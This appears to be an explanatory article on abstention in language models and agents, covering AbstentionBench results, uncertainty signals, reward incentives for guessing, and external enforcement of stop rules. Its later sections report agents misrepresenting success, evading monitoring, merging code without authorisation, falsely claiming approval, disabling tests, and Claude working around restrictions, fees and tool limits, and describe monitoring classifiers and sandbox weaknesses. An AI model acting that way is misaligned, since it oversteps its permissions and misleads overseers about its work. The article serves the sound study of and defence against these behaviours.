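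Unfamiliarity would also be a poor guide to when a model should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give. The wording is ordinary, but nobody can answer without the dog's weight. A request for a limerick about a walrus and a tax form may resemble nothing in the training data and still be easy. Researchers therefore ask whether the model can give a good answer, much as proponents of out-of-model-scope detection did for images.

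| Situation | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A dose per kilogram without the dog's weight | Ask for the weight |
| False premise | "Why did Australia leave the European Union?" | Correct the premise |
| A fact the model does not know | The opening hours of a village shop | Admit it, or look the hours up |
| No permission | A task that requires deleting another team's files | Stop and ask |

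The last row differs from the others because the model may be fully capable of the task, in which case an uncertainty signal does not help.

### Four signals and their blind spots

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence worked poorly or did not carry over to new settings, and others in which a suitable prompt or further training improved it. A confidence threshold lets through every confident error. In *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026) make the same objection to scores computed from the probabilities of the model's words. These scores measure how predictable the wording is, and a common misconception can be very predictable. Their system adds four other checks, including one for questions about events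 after the model's training, and runs the checks that need the least computation first.

Measuring agreement between samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. The operator asks the same question ten times and abstains if the answers differ too much in meaning. This catches many invented details, because a model with no basis for a date may produce a different one each time. But if all ten answers to the prednisone question assume a 10 kg dog, they will agree on 50 mg and the operator will not abstain. Ten samples from one model are also a weaker test than an ensemble of ten models, because the samples share any errors from the same training run.

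*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it cannot. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read this information from the model's internal activations. The probe needs labelled examples, so Lee and Kang's warning applies, and the probe may learn to recognise one collection of unanswerable questions by its style. It also needs access to the activations, which companies that sell a model only as an online service seldom give.

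*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a related group of detectors transfers. These detectors judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, not whether the answer is right. Every existing detector it tested lost at least 15 points of AUROC when the subject, the model or the language changed, and one fell from 77% to 48% when the language changed. Random variation between runs accounted for over 80% of the instability in verdicts, although the researchers had expected the shift to explain most of it. Their own detector, which reads activations, abstained on 51% of the reasoning it checked to keep a guaranteed error rate. An ensemble of four runs of a simpler detector was almost as stable.

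The remaining option is to have a second model check the first one's answer. The second model can look up facts and compare sources, but if both models were trained on the same mistaken web pages, both may accept the mistake. A checker also has its own error rate, which affects the main benchmark for abstention too.

### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Sixteen datasets came from earlier work on subjects such as medicine, geography and moral dilemmas, and a seventeenth contains mathematical word problems altered so that they have no solution. They made the other three from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting the information before the final question. The questions fall into six groups: answers nobody knows, false premises, answers that may have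 changed since training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The benchmark does not cover refusals for safety or policy reasons.

Abstention here includes "I don't know", a request for clarification, a caveat about what cannot be answered, and a partial answer. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and response and decides whether the response abstains. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. If the judge's errors were equally likely in both directions, then

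measured recall = 0.88 × true recall + 0.12 × (1 − true recall)

and a true recall of 90% would appear as 80%. Yet some models had nearly perfect recall on one dataset and almost none on another, so the judge's errors must be concentrated on certain kinds of question. Comparing two models on one dataset is therefore safer than comparing one model's results on two.

No model did well throughout. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, and increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. More accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing context, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

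Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they were trained. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and less even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. In other cases the model made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

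The way developers reward these models may explain this. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scheme that gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and at most 0.2 by abstaining. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, guessing would score −0.6 on average and abstaining would be better.

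The 2025 results are for models that their developers have since replaced. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the benchmark in 2026 on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading ones. For a model with 14 billion, they measured recall before and after training on mathematics, with and without an instruction to abstain when appropriate:

| | Recall without the instruction | Recall with the instruction |
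|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| After training | 45.2% | 49.9% |

Reasoning training raised abstention recall here when the prompt did not tell the model that it may decline. But the instruction became less effective, adding 21 points before training and only 5 afterwards. An operator who relies on such an instruction should measure its effect again after every model update.

Li, Zhou and colleagues propose an extra stage in which the model learns to compare two worked solutions and pick the more trustworthy. This stage raised the trained model's average in mathematics by 2.2 points and its F1 score for abstention by 5.6. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that are justified. Small amounts of data can also raise or lower abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, selected 2.5% of the example answers used to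 train four small models. Replacing these with abstentions raised recall, and replacing them with direct answers lowered it. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

High precision on the benchmark can also mislead because, as with the image detector's flags, precision depends on how common the target cases are. Without the instruction, the trained 14-billion-parameter model had a precision of 92.8% and abstained on 22.7% of all questions, which implies that about 47% of the questions were unanswerable. If only 2% of an operator's questions are unanswerable, and the model declines the same shares of answerable and unanswerable questions as it did on the benchmark, only about 23% of its abstentions will be justified.

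### Guessing rates and accuracy

AbstentionBench includes few questions that have a known answer which the model happens not to know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis covers these with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions that a model does not answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

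In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' October results were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra guessed most often of these four models, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks it second in accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

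The two numbers belong together, because a model can reduce its guessing rate by declining more questions, including some it would have got right. A model that declined everything would have a rate of 0%. Take an invented model that faces 1,000 questions, first as it is and then with a strict threshold on its confidence:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Errors among answers given |
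|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 600 | 236 | 164 | 59% | 28% |
| Strict threshold | 400 | 36 | 564 | 6% | 8% |

The threshold prevents 200 wrong answers but adds 400 abstentions, half of them on questions the model would have answered correctly. Under the cost rule for abstaining, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as an abstention, which is surely true for questions about drug doses but may not be for pub-quiz practice.

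The guessing rate excludes lucky guesses, which count as correct answers and raise accuracy. A high rate can also accompany few errors, because a more accurate model has fewer questions left to get wrong. At 90% accuracy, a guessing rate of 59% means 59 wrong answers in 1,000, while at 40% accuracy a rate of 11% means 66. An operator who wants to know how often users will receive a false answer needs to count wrong answers on the kind of question those users ask.

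### When an agent should stop and ask

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it, but an agent acts on its own conclusions. Some of its actions, such as submitting a form or deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone. For an agent, abstaining means stopping or asking before such an action, while reversible actions can be reviewed afterward.

Limiting questions to irreversible actions also reduces interruptions. Suppose a task takes 100 actions, three of them irreversible, and a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions. Checking every action would interrupt 63% of tasks that need no interruption, while checking only the three irreversible actions would interrupt 3%.

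Whether the agent should ask every time depends on how many of its mistakes the person answering would catch. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the person's time and a mistake takes ten hours to repair. If the person catches every mistake, asking saves time whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 300, so even an agent that is right 99.5% of the time should ask. If the person catches only half, the chance has to be above 1 in 150, and the same agent should go ahead without asking. At 50 tasks a day with three questions each, the person would spend five hours a day approving actions that are nearly always fine, and nurses stop responding to alarms under those conditions. Designers can avoid some questions by making actions reversible, such as having the agent save an email as a draft or move files to a folder that empties after a month.

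Tests of whether agents stop can also be misleading. In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and a wrong one lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the purpose incorrectly. An agent that mistakes a warning for a puzzle to solve may continue where it would have stopped in real work. Another test could just as easily produce the opposite error, so operators can't correct for the gap with a fixed allowance and have to check a sample of real decisions.

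*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found failures there too. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it. An agent's report that it asked for permission is therefore weak evidence that it did.

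### Why a stop rule needs enforcement outside the model

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
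- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier. In most of these cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

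None of the four uncertainty signals is designed to detect whether an action has been permitted. A model may have high confidence in a method for getting past a fee, and ten samples may all give the same method. A rule in the model's instructions leaves the judgement about permission to the same model that is doing the task. If the model wrongly concludes that a restriction does not apply, the rule will not stop it. Even a correct judgement may not be enough, since the coding agents that disabled tests did so against their own reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found doubts in models' reasoning that did not carry through to the final answer.

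Enforcement outside the model does not depend on the model following instructions. The most reliable form is to withhold the means to act. An agent without a password for the payment system cannot make a payment. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that, after the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This has the same advantage and drawback as keeping driverless cars off freeways.

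Where an agent needs broad access, a separate program can check each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This design includes a trigger, an immediate action and someone to notify, which are three of the things an escalation specification has to define. For ordinary work, an approval step could hold the action until a person decides, and accept only approvals that the agent cannot write itself.

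Such a classifier is also a detector, so its operator has to measure its misses and false alarms. A false alarm that ends the task can wipe out hours of finished work, so pausing may be better than stopping if the agent can do no harm while it waits.

Fixed barriers also have faults. Anthropic searched records of recent evaluations in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it tests models. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but models had used mistakes in how people set the sandbox up, though without compromising any outside system. A barrier is still easier to test than a model's judgement, because the tester doesn't have to guess what the model will find unfamiliar. A script with the agent's credentials can attempt each forbidden action and confirm that it fails, both before the agent starts work and after every change to the set-up.
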